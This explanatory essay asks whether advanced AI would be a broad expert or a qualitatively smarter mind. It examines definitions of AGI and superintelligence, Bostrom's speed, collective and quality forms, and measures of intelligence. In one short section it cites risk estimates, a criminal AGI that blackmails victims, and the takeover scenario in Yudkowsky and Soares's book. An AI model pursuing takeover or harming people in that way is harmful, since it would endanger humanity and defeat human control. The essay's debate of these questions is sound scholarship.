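# Would advanced AI be a broad expert or qualitatively smarter than humans?

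## The two accounts and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does some intellectual work better than people do, and many researchers expect it to do most such work better one day. They disagree about how it would be better. On the broad-expert account, an advanced AI would be about as good as the best humans in nearly every field, and it would outdo any person or institution because it covers all the fields at once, works fast and runs in many copies. On the qualitative account, it would have cognitive abilities that humans lack, and humans could not make up the difference with more time, people or knowledge.

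Alzheimer's disease is a case where the two accounts differ. Existing drugs slow the disease a little, but none cures it. Suppose a research institute gives an AI its laboratories and budget and tells it to find a cure.

On the broad-expert account, the AI would go about this much as an ideal institute would. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's long essay *Keep the Future Human*, describes a system that takes in all of a hospital's patient data, keeps up with every new medical paper, designs treatments and manages clinical trials, at or above the level of the hospital's top specialist in each area, and does so for several hospitals at once. Such a system might succeed where medicine has failed because knowledge of the disease is scattered among geneticists, immunologists, chemists and statisticians who read only a fraction of one another's work,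 and because many decent ideas wait years for someone with the time to test them. The cure might surprise everybody, but a good specialist could follow each step that led to it, and a large enough human effort would probably have found it eventually.

Someone who holds the qualitative account can accept all of this and still doubt that it is enough. The disease may arise from so many interacting processes that no concept a human can grasp describes it, and ten thousand neurologists would then fail to understand it for the same reason that one does. An AI with the missing ability might form a concept that biology has no word for and use it to predict correctly which treatment will work, while specialists who study its explanation for years still cannot see why the prediction was right.

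Neither account implies a quick cure, because cells grow at their own pace and trials in patients take years, however clever the designer. *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), warns that even an AI far beyond human level would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can take a cure for ageing, for example, for granted. AI's work in biology is still at an early stage. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, relays OpenAI's claim that 35 of 322 laboratory-made proteins (about 11%), with shapes designed by its model GPT-6.2, attached to their targets. A protein that attaches to its target is still far from being a medicine, and a result like this fits either account.

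### AGI, superintelligence and the human standard

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that does most cognitive tasks about as well as a human. Superintelligence (ASI) is an AI that far exceeds human performance across virtually all cognitive domains. Both definitions compare AI to humans, but authors differ widely on which humans they mean.

Genewein and colleagues take the median person: their AGI matches an ordinary individual on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter, which Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, quotes, asks for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so the standard there is whoever now does the job. Aguirre sets the bar much higher. What he calls full AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and he points out that no human has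 an intelligence of this type. Only a large collection of top experts would have it, if one could combine them. He also objects to the phrase "human level" as such, since people differ enormously in any given skill, and since an AI may be far above them in one skill and far below in another. (The oddest standard is financial. By Aguirre's account, leaked documents reportedly showed that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that brings OpenAI $100 billion.)

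The choice of standard affects what people claim. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Later that month Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that current systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. Brockman and Mitchell surely disagree about some facts, but they may also have different ideas of what AGI requires.

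The meaning of "superintelligence" varies even more. A petition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, describes AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each human individually or all of them together. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, told CBS News that an AI, or a cluster of AIs, smarter than all eight billion people together would certainly count as superintelligence.

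Genewein and colleagues give the most exact definition. Their ASI reliably outperforms a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years, and it takes perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because otherwise a human group could in principle pass any test by first building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. They also consider, but set aside, a stricter definition, on which an AI is superintelligent once it does as well alone as with a large group of humans.

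These definitions concern how well a system performs, while the two accounts disagree about where the performance comes from. Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 expert-years. Aguirre suggests, as a bare minimum for superintelligence, many AGIs that run at 100 times human speed. At that speed, a thousand copies of a merely expert AI would do the same amount of work in one year. If expert labour were all that mattered, and if it divided well among the copies, a system with no ability foreign to humans could pass DeepMind's test for superintelligence, so predicting superintelligence is compatible with either account.

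The term has recently taken on a looser meaning as well. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* quotes a joint statement in which United States security agencies refer to the "rapid evolution of SI", short for "super intelligence". The agencies mean today's AI, which none of the definitions above would include.

### Who holds which view

The best-known image for the broad-expert account comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote of a "country of geniuses". The image compares AI to human geniuses and places its advantage in their number, but it does not commit him to the claim that AI could never go further. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect less. They argue that AI may prove to be a "normal technology", which Genewein and colleagues explain as one with profound effects,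 but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones.

On the other side, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguished AI that is merely faster or more numerous than humans from AI that is qualitatively smarter, and took the last possibility seriously. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect machine minds to outclass human thought altogether. All three draw on the mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including the design of better machines.

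*From AGI to ASI*, which first appeared in June 2026, falls between the two accounts. Genewein and colleagues write that a system at the level of human experts across a broad set of tasks, and no higher, would "arguably also constitute a form of artificial superintelligence". They place it between their AGI and their ASI, and draw no finer distinctions because their purposes don't require them. Their remark is sensible, since nobody is an expert in everything and a machine that was would already be unlike any person. But it settles only what to call such a machine, and leaves open whether a different kind of intelligence lies beyond it. They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts whole collectives of AIs, because digital minds have advantages, such as exact copying, that grow with computing power.

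People often confuse this dispute with two others. The first is about when advanced AI will arrive. CBS News reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks superintelligence could emerge within one to ten years, while Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks AI will need years, if not decades, to match human skills comprehensively. Either forecast could be right under either account. For example, someone could expect AI to become a broad expert within three years but never become qualitatively smarter than humans.

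The second is about safety. In the same report, Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, gives a chance of more than 10% that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Such fears need not depend on the qualitative account. Aguirre asks his readers to imagine a criminal syndicate with a full AGI that hacks, impersonates and blackmails thousands of victims at once and keeps ahead of the police. Nothing in that scenario requires a thought that a human criminal could not have. The qualitative account also does not entail disaster, since a mind with unfamiliar abilities might use them to cure Alzheimer's.

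### How current systems get their abilities

Much of the argument depends on how developers build these systems, most of which are language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in text and gives a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. The program writes by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and running the function again.

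Developers set the adjustable values mostly in pretraining. They run the network over an enormous body of text, most of it written by humans, and adjust the values to raise the probability the network gives to the word that actually came next. The usual penalty for each guess is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the right word, so the penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and about 4.6 if *p* was one in a hundred. To lower the average penalty, the network has to learn grammar, then facts, then many of the patterns by which people reason. This training is the simplest reason to expect a broad expert, because the text includes the work of specialists in every field and no person could read more than a small fraction of it. It is also a reason to doubt that such a system would go beyond human ideas, since it learned from them.

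Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of examples. The model attempts a task. A program or a judge then scores the attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The score can depend on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, or whether software passes its tests. A high-scoring attempt does not have to be one that a human could have produced.

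In self-play, the score comes from contests between copies of the same system. The opponent improves as the learner does, so practice never becomes too easy. DeepMind's game program AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way from the rules alone, without any human games. People who hold the qualitative account give such cases a lot of weight. But Genewein and colleagues note that such loops often reach a plateau, citing AlphaZero itself. Also, a chess game has a clear winner within the hour, whereas the score for a proposed Alzheimer's cure arrives after years of trials.

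Developers can also get more out of a finished model by using more computation when it answers. Genewein and colleagues call this test-time scaling and say that it can take a model beyond the limits of its training. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or it may produce many answers from which a checking procedure selects one. With the second method, if each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* and the checker never errs, the probability of getting a correct answer from *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, 300 attempts yield a correct answer about 95% of the time, but if *p* is zero, more attempts don't help.

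The formula gives a rough model of the disagreement if each attempt stands for a human researcher. On the broad-expert account, good experts have a small but real chance of solving nearly any problem that an AI could solve, so more experts and more years will eventually solve it. On the qualitative account, there are problems that humans have no chance, or practically none, of solving, but that some possible AI could solve. The model underestimates human researchers because it treats their attempts as independent. Researchers learn from one another's failures, so a community can solve a problem that looked hopeless to each of its members.

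### The strongest systems in late 2026

As of December 2026, the best systems do some work that would earn a specialist a reputation and do other work badly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that within ten days in November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google completed its Gemini 4 series and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and, in 30 hours, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. These are a vendor's claims about its own product. A month later, CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that AI models had recently solved century-old mathematics problems and that advances in AI had helped prompt official warnings about encryption,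 although the same agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. According to a Macedonian news report, Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, the evaluation group METR found, with many uncertainties, that Anthropic's internal models roughly double the pace of the company's AI progress. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared the new models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, from chip design to law, and found that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering.

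## What "qualitatively smarter" could mean

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom tried to explain what it would mean for a machine to be smarter than humans rather than just faster. The third chapter divides superintelligence into three forms, and people still use his terms when they debate the question.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do whatever a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. His example is a computer simulation of a human brain, which at 10,000 times normal speed would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times normal speed, it would do a thousand years of thinking in one working day. The world around it would not speed up, so a three-year trial of an Alzheimer's drug would seem to last 30,000 years to a mind running at 10,000 times our speed.

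A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation across many very general fields. In Bostrom's view, a 50% rise in the world's population would fall far short of this standard. He imagines a planet called MegaEarth, with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 such people would live there at the same time.

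Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a mind that is at least as fast as a human one and "vastly qualitatively smarter". This definition is close to circular, and he admits that the idea is murky, because nobody has met a mind above the top of the human range. His first of two comparisons is with animals. Chimpanzees and dolphins cannot do what humans do even after intensive training, and neither slow thinking nor a lack of company explains why. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than ours, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies. Many distinctly human abilities are also highly developed in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers. Something about how the human brain is organised must matter, and a quality superintelligence would exceed us by at least as much as we exceed these animals.

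The other comparison is with people who lack one particular ability. Someone with congenital amusia cannot recognise or hum a simple tune but is normal in most other respects. General intelligence does not supply the musical talent this person lacks. Bostrom suggests that there may be other talents of this sort that no human has.

These comparisons are strong evidence that minds can differ in quality, but weaker evidence about what lies above the human level, because humans can often work around a missing talent. A person with amusia can still identify a tune by measuring its frequencies, while a chimpanzee has no comparable way around its lack of grammar. Whether humans could always find such workarounds is a large, separate question.

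The three forms also overlap. Bostrom thinks that a collective could become so tightly integrated that it turned into a single mind, and thereby a quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, argues that anything a larger number of minds can do, a faster mind could do too. A mind that runs ten times as fast can do the work of ten minds in turn, without needing to communicate, but ten minds cannot always match the fast one because some tasks have steps that must follow in order. For example, ten people who look for the same fact online will find it only a little sooner than one person would. The post considers the objection that groups bring together different kinds of knowledge and different approaches, and replies that a fast mind could try different approaches at different times. This works only if the fast mind can think of those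 approaches, and speed alone does not remove its blind spots.

### Direct and indirect reach

A mind's direct reach is what it can do as it is. Its indirect reach also includes what it could do after building new technology, including better minds. Bostrom concedes that all three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time create the other two. Humans share this indirect reach if we are eventually able to build a superintelligence of any form.

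If the broad-expert account is right about the first advanced AI, but that AI could build a qualitatively smarter one, then the account describes only one stage of AI's development, not necessarily the last. A defender can reply that no qualitatively smarter mind is possible, or that building one would take so long or cost so much that the world will have only broad experts for generations. Bostrom's concession rules out neither reply, since it concerns what a superintelligence could do "over time" and gives no dates. But it does mean that we need to separate two disagreements: what a given system can do directly, and whether systems with a greater direct reach will soon follow it.

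The distinction also shows what is wrong with arguing that humans are equal to AI because they could build the AI and so solve any problem it could solve. That argument is about indirect reach. Genewein and colleagues rule it out by limiting their imagined experts to the technology of 2010.

A subtler version appears in *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a comment thread from the reading group. A participant cites an endnote in which Bostrom claims that humans can solve every problem a computer can, because a person can carry out the steps of any program by hand. This raises the question of whether a quality superintelligence would be anything more than a very fast human.

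Suppose that an AI needs a trillion arithmetical operations to produce one word, and that a clerk with a pencil does one operation per second. The clerk would need about 32,000 years for each word. The clerk wouldn't need to understand the answer, just as a computer chip doesn't, and couldn't start until somebody else had written the program. It seems odd to credit the clerk with the AI's intelligence. Still, the participant is right that humans could in principle solve any problem a computer can, so any useful definition of a problem beyond humans has to account for time.

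Bostrom doubts that the three forms have a definite order in direct reach. Speed helps most with long chains of steps, and numbers help most with work that divides into parts. Quality would be the most capable form "in some vague sense", because it could solve problems that the others in practice cannot. He expects these to be problems whose parts all depend on one another, so that nobody can check a piece of the solution separately. As an example from within the human range, he suggests that an office building full of hacks probably could not have produced the equal of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. This supports the view that many weaker writers cannot replace a genius, but the broad-expert account assumes a building full of writers as good as Proust, and the example doesn't show what they would be unable to write.

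### Four senses of the phrase

Someone who calls an AI "qualitatively smarter" than humans may be making any of four claims.

In the most modest sense, a qualitatively smarter AI does the same tasks as humans, but far better. *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to enhance human intellect, notes that writers typically explain superintelligence this way, as "more of the same".

A stronger claim is that the AI can solve some problems that no number of humans could solve in any feasible time.

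A third claim is that the AI thinks in concepts that humans could not grasp even if it tried to teach them. Bostrom suggests one way this might happen. People can hold only four or five items in mind at once, and a mind with a much larger working memory might see at a glance relationships that people can only work through piece by piece. Genewein and colleagues report N. Lawrence's idea that humans think in broad abstractions because they communicate very slowly compared with how much their brains process. Machines exchange data so quickly that they may not need such abstractions, and so may never learn to form them, or may form finer ones that look nothing like ours. Lawrence's idea is as much a doubt about AI as a prediction of its superiority, since a concept that is foreign to us is a sign of intelligence only if it leads to better predictions or solutions.

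The last claim is that an AI shown the same observations as a human would learn far more from them. There is a limit to this, because observations contain only so much information. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to be biased so that it lands heads 60% of the time, and five tosses all come up heads. The odds that the coin is biased are now 1.2^5, or about 2.5 to 1, and no mind, however smart, could justify higher odds from those tosses alone. Humans often fall well short of the limit in complicated matters, so an AI may have plenty of room to do better.

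An AI could satisfy any one of these claims and none of the others. A chess program that beats every grandmaster has a large margin, but a grandmaster may be able to learn to understand all of its moves. An AI might find an Alzheimer's drug using a concept no biologist can follow, even though a laboratory could have found the same drug without that concept by testing every candidate for twenty years. Or an AI might learn Portuguese from a hundredth of the speech a child hears, but end up speaking it about as well as a native speaker.

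Current systems probably do worst at learning from little evidence. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that GPT-5 had memorised vastly more shallow patterns than a child would use, while the child relies on deeper ones. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo names data efficiency as one of two limitations of current methods that he finds especially plausible, though he thinks there has been some progress. Both are judgments rather than measurements, and they predate the models of late 2026.

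An AI would be qualitatively smarter than humans only if it could solve problems we never could or grasp concepts we can't. Outperforming us by a large margin is not enough, because more people or more time might close the gap. Using evidence better than we do is enough only where we cannot collect more of it. Linear A, an undeciphered script from Bronze Age Crete, may be such a case, since adding scholars would not add inscriptions. If an AI could decipher it from the inscriptions we have, and human scholars never could, then its skill with evidence would have solved a problem beyond us. But the surviving inscriptions may not contain enough information for anyone to decipher the script.

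### A calculator, a proof, a million physicists and a perfect memory

Bostrom lists the calculator among the machines that already outperform humans in a narrow field. Its margin is enormous, and it has no concepts to teach. The claim about problems is awkward here, because computers can already do calculations that no number of humans could finish by hand in a feasible time. An ordinary laptop does billions of multiplications per second. If all eight billion people alive did one every ten seconds, they would manage only 800 million per second. By that standard, computers became qualitatively smarter than humanity decades ago.

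The comparison should let humans use computers too, since a laptop already beats humans without tools and nobody means that by "qualitatively smarter". The question is then what remains beyond them. Genewein and colleagues' limit of 2010 also allows computers, since an expert in 2010 had one. This makes the claim depend on a date, which is a little untidy, but I do not see how to avoid it, because humans with unlimited tools can build the AI.

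A very long proof is harder to classify. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that produce hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many of them written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If a Lean proof had ten billion steps, one person reading nonstop at a second per step would need 317 years to finish it. Ten thousand readers could divide it up and finish in about 35 eight-hour days, but even if they each understood every step they read, none of them would understand the proof as a whole.

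Whether the AI that wrote the proof has a concept that humans lack depends on how the proof works. The ten billion steps may all follow from a single idea that the AI has but cannot explain to us, which would satisfy the claim about concepts. Or the proof may just work through an immense list of cases. Then there is no further idea to grasp, and the AI's only advantage is that it can work through more cases than we can. Both kinds of proof would pass the computer's check, so passing it doesn't show which kind we have.

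Suppose an able physicist of 1850, who has never heard of Maxwell's equations, radioactivity or quantum mechanics, were copied a million times, and the copies had laboratories and unlimited time. They could probably work out quantum mechanics, since the people who did so in the 1920s had the same kind of brain and numbered far fewer than a million. If so, the copies would solve a problem far beyond any one physicist of their day without being qualitatively smarter than that physicist in any sense the qualitative account needs. A patient teacher with a modern textbook could probably also explain quantum mechanics to the original physicist in a few years, so a concept that no one has yet formed may still be one that people can learn with the right training.

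There are reasons to doubt how much a million copies could accomplish, however. Bostrom thinks collectives do well on tasks that need many perspectives, but copies start with only one. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a commenter argues that adding scientists accomplishes almost nothing. By the commenter's count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about the same factor. The commenter's explanation is that a scientific community can absorb only so many new ideas. Another participant, who worked on the carbon material graphene, instead blames the lack of easy discoveries. The first graphene experiments were fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize, but within years a publishable experiment required stacked sheets of graphene and boron nitride with wires in exact positions.

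The two explanations have opposite implications for our physicists. If easy discoveries run out, the copies are well placed, since most of modern physics was still undiscovered in 1850. If attention is the bottleneck, they will write more papers than they can read. The count deserves little weight because it rests on four lists of significant advances, and people who compile such lists may choose about as many entries for each period regardless of how much happened in it.

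Finally, imagine a woman who remembers everything she has ever read or heard. She recalls far more than other people, but they can catch up with notes and a library. She may also learn more from the same evidence, since she loses none of it, but only if she draws general lessons from what she stores. Notes might not make up for an unlimited *working* memory, because people who go through them a few at a time might never see the whole pattern at once, which is where Bostrom locates the advantage. Of the four cases, this is the one in which an increase in quantity alone looks most likely to produce a new kind of understanding, though nobody knows how large the increase would have to be.

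### Better than whom, and by how much?

Writers who set a threshold for superintelligence mostly compare the AI with some group of humans and avoid the word "qualitative". Participants in one online debate about AI risk disagree about which group to use. Some want to keep the older meaning, an intellect far beyond the most gifted individuals, and complain that marketing has stretched the word to cover systems with a few superhuman skills. Others think a simple, attractive word will always drift like this. They would let "superintelligence" cover the weaker systems and use a clumsier name, "overwhelming superintelligence", for an AI that outclasses humanity as a whole, because that is the AI they fear most.

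Critics of the new name object that an AI's ability to overwhelm humanity depends on humanity's defences as well as the AI's intelligence. An AI might overwhelm a badly defended world without being qualitatively smarter than the people in it. Another participant points out that "humanity as a whole" is not a definite opponent, because people can coordinate only a fraction of their combined intelligence. It is also unclear how many cooperating copies of an AI should count as one.

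Yudkowsky and Soares use both comparisons, under different names. In their supplement, they call an AI "smarter-than-human" if it is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true, even if its lead is small and top humans still do better at a few tasks. They reserve "superintelligence" for AI that no individual or real-world group can compete with at all in any practically important domain. They say their book mostly uses the terms interchangeably. But the difference matters to the book's takeover scenario, which begins with an AI that is only smarter-than-human. They think an AI may not need to be a superintelligence to cause human extinction.

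Genewein and colleagues' definition compares AI with an imagined group of experts, who may come from anywhere in the human population and who don't quarrel, duplicate work or lose documents as real groups do. In this respect, DeepMind's standard is harder to meet than Yudkowsky and Soares's, although Yudkowsky and Soares require AI to outperform humans by a wider margin.

Genewein and colleagues use "human obsolescence" for the stricter definition they set aside, under which humans can add nothing to the system. They note that this could be a much higher bar, because humans who use AI may keep contributing long after AI has passed their first threshold. They also worry that the name could mislead people, since humans would still have to direct even such a system towards results they find worthwhile. I doubt that this definition picks out a different kind of intelligence. If a system already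 does the work of a million experts, another ten thousand people add 1% to its labour, and its performance is virtually the same with or without them.

The AI Futures Project instead defines superintelligence by how far AI surpasses the best humans. The April 2025 version of *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines it as AI that is "2x better at every cognitive task" relative to the best human professional than that professional is relative to the median one. In December 2025, the project weakened the wording slightly by requiring the AI's lead over the best humans to be "2x greater" than their lead over the median professional at *virtually all* tasks rather than every one. It also redefined the median professional as the person who would be in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, an American university entrance test, had trained for the job. Otherwise the threshold would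 depend on how many people enter a profession and how good they are.

What is twice a gap in ability? In 2025 the forecasters gave two answers. For a related milestone, an AI that does AI research, Kokotajlo and Lifland first used a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher's work is worth 10 times the median researcher's, the AI's must be worth 100 times the best researcher's. (They also describe the difference as "2 doublings more", which would make it 40 times, so the wording is loose.) The later version uses standard deviations, the usual unit of spread in a population. If *s* is a score in standard deviations above the median, the condition is

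*s*(AI) − *s*(best) = 2 × (*s*(best) − *s*(median)).

The median score is zero, so the AI must score three times as far above the median as the best human does. If the best human is one in a million, they are about 4.75 standard deviations above the median on a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the AI must be about 14.3 above it. On that curve, a person with the AI's score would be born about once in 5 × 10^45 births, and only around 10^11 humans have ever lived.

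The AI Futures Project uses separate terms for superintelligence and for AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The latter is close to what the broad-expert account predicts, but the two differ only by a margin of ability. A mind at 14.3 standard deviations might have concepts that humans could never learn, or it might do what the best human experts do far more reliably. The formula doesn't distinguish between these cases, and it assumes that one scale still measures ability that far beyond any person who has lived.

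## Whether intelligence can be measured on one scale

People who call an AI "above", "below" or "level with" humans usually assume that one number can express how able a mind is. The AI Futures Project's formula is based on the same assumption. But even in simple cases, the ranking can depend on how much weight each subject gets, and the scores don't determine the right weights. Suppose that system X scores 95, 60 and 40 out of 100 in mathematics, biology and law, and system Y scores 70 in each. If the subjects count equally, Y leads by 70 to 65. If mathematics has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, X leads by 77 to 70. When biology and law share the remaining weight equally, X leads if mathematics counts for more than 4/9 of the total.

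### The Legg–Hutter measure

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), proposed weights that are meant not to depend on human tastes. (Both later helped to write DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*.) They take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they define it by the formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

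where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment μ is a task and the rules for how it responds to those actions. It gives rewards that total at most 1, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The result, Υ (a Greek capital upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

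The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. If one environment takes ten more bits to describe than another, it counts 1/1,024 as much, so a lead of 0.8 in the complex environment is worth less than a lead of 0.001 in the simple one. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to follow, although the polynomial 2*k*^4 − 20*k*^3 + 70*k*^2 − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The weights reward agents that predict the simple pattern.

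A simple environment can still be hard. Go has short rules but is very difficult to play well, while a complex, highly detailed world is easy if every action earns the full reward.

By this measure Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has very little intelligence, because it can play only one game. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well in the past. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment before each move, is at the top of the scale. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans belong. Much of the human brain handles information from the human senses, so they wonder whether we would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms.

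Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because nobody can calculate K. To prove that a program is the shortest one for its job, you would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. The length of a program that does the job therefore gives only an upper limit on K. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that this makes it hard to build a practical test. One approach is to generate programs at random, use them as test environments and average the agent's scores.

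The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, because the same program can be shorter in one language than in another. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would be a very simple environment and Deep Blue would move up the ranking. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple languages to make little difference for highly intelligent machines, but they concede they have no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions, but rejects their use of Occam's razor to justify the weights.

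The formula also ignores thinking time, which is a bigger drawback for the dispute between the two accounts. An agent that needs a century to choose each move gets the same score as one that makes the same choices in a second. Legg and Hutter intend this because they regard efficiency as separate from intelligence, but speed, one of AI's main advantages on the broad-expert account, therefore adds nothing to Υ.

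Genewein and colleagues use the measure loosely, as a reason to think of machine intelligence as a continuum from AGI through ASI to AIXI, which doesn't require exact thresholds. But a continuum has no point where a difference in kind begins, so it suits the idea that an AI might be far better than humans more than the idea that it might think in concepts we could not learn.

### Strange intelligence

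In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reach the opposite conclusion from almost the same definition. They too treat intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. But they think there is no correct way to list or weight these goals and environments, so for any formula that yields an overall score, another formula is about as plausible and yields a very different score.

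Legg and Hutter give a partial answer by offering a list of tasks and a set of weights, but a task's weight in their measure, Υ, has nothing to do with its importance to anyone. People who want to know whether AI will surpass medical researchers care about a few very complex environments, such as the human body, which get almost no weight in Υ. Giving these environments more weight because we care about them would make the measure depend on human tastes again.

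A single scale would be less arbitrary if general intelligence were a real, single ability that underlies performance on every task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that it is, and cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have several more specific intellectual abilities. Human vision, for example, requires extremely complex processing, but it is unclear why it should belong to the same ability as solving verbal puzzles. A scale that excluded vision would omit a large part of human cognition. They also point out that language models can beat the human average on IQ tests, and that this plainly does not show that the models have human-level general intelligence.

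Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours, in its behaviour or its inner workings, and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. They expect AI to be strange, combining superhuman ability in some domains with poor performance in others and sometimes making mistakes that few humans would make. Their main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that no human notices, yet a program that normally labels pictures well will get it wrong. In experiments that Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite, the programs responded consistently to features of the image that people cannot see, which counts against some critics' conclusion that such programs understand nothing. Humans have blind spots too, including optical illusions, and nobody takes those as proof that we lack general intelligence.

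A system's general intelligence cannot be judged from one bizarre failure or one brilliant result. But a system that fails at many kinds of tasks achieves fewer goals in fewer environments, which makes it less general by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition.

They also predict that humans will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI has a different architecture from ours, so a mixture of strengths and weaknesses is much more likely than an AI that beats us at virtually everything. This does not follow. A different architecture is a reason to expect an uneven profile, but an uneven profile can still be higher than ours at every point. A system Z that scores 96, 75 and 72 in our three subjects is uneven, yet it beats both X and Y whatever positive weights we choose. The definition of superintelligence as AI that far exceeds humans across virtually all domains describes this sort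 of lead. It requires an agreed list of domains, which is hard enough, but not a way to trade one domain off against another. "Human level", the phrase Aguirre objects to, has a much more serious problem, because an AI with a mixed profile has no overall level until somebody chooses the weights.

### Speed of learning as an alternative

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) also argues that we should stop using humans as the standard. The four authors include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. They argue that human intelligence is specialised for the tasks that mattered in our evolution, and that we feel general only because we don't notice what we can't do. For example, Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is bad at chess compared with computers.

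Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objects that the brain is extremely general, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The reply seems right. A clerk who would need 32,000 years to work out an AI's next word by hand is general in Hassabis's sense, but too slow to be useful.

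In place of AGI they propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. This would make scores harder to inflate, because a developer can train a system on questions similar to those in a fixed test but can't as easily prepare it for a task that nobody has seen before. Some researchers build tests out of unfamiliar tasks for this reason. The proposal also resembles Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, which rewards an agent for learning quickly from experience.

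However, speed of learning does not avoid the problem of weights. Suppose one system learns a new language in one day and a new laboratory technique in 100 days, while another needs ten days for each. The second is faster on the ordinary average, 10 days against 50.5. On the geometric mean, which multiplies the two times and takes the square root, they tie at ten days. A translation agency would still prefer the first system. Goldfeder and colleagues limit SAI to tasks with "utility", but they leave the word undefined and call its exact meaning "largely orthogonal" to their argument. Yet the meaning matters to their argument because it determines which tasks go into the test.

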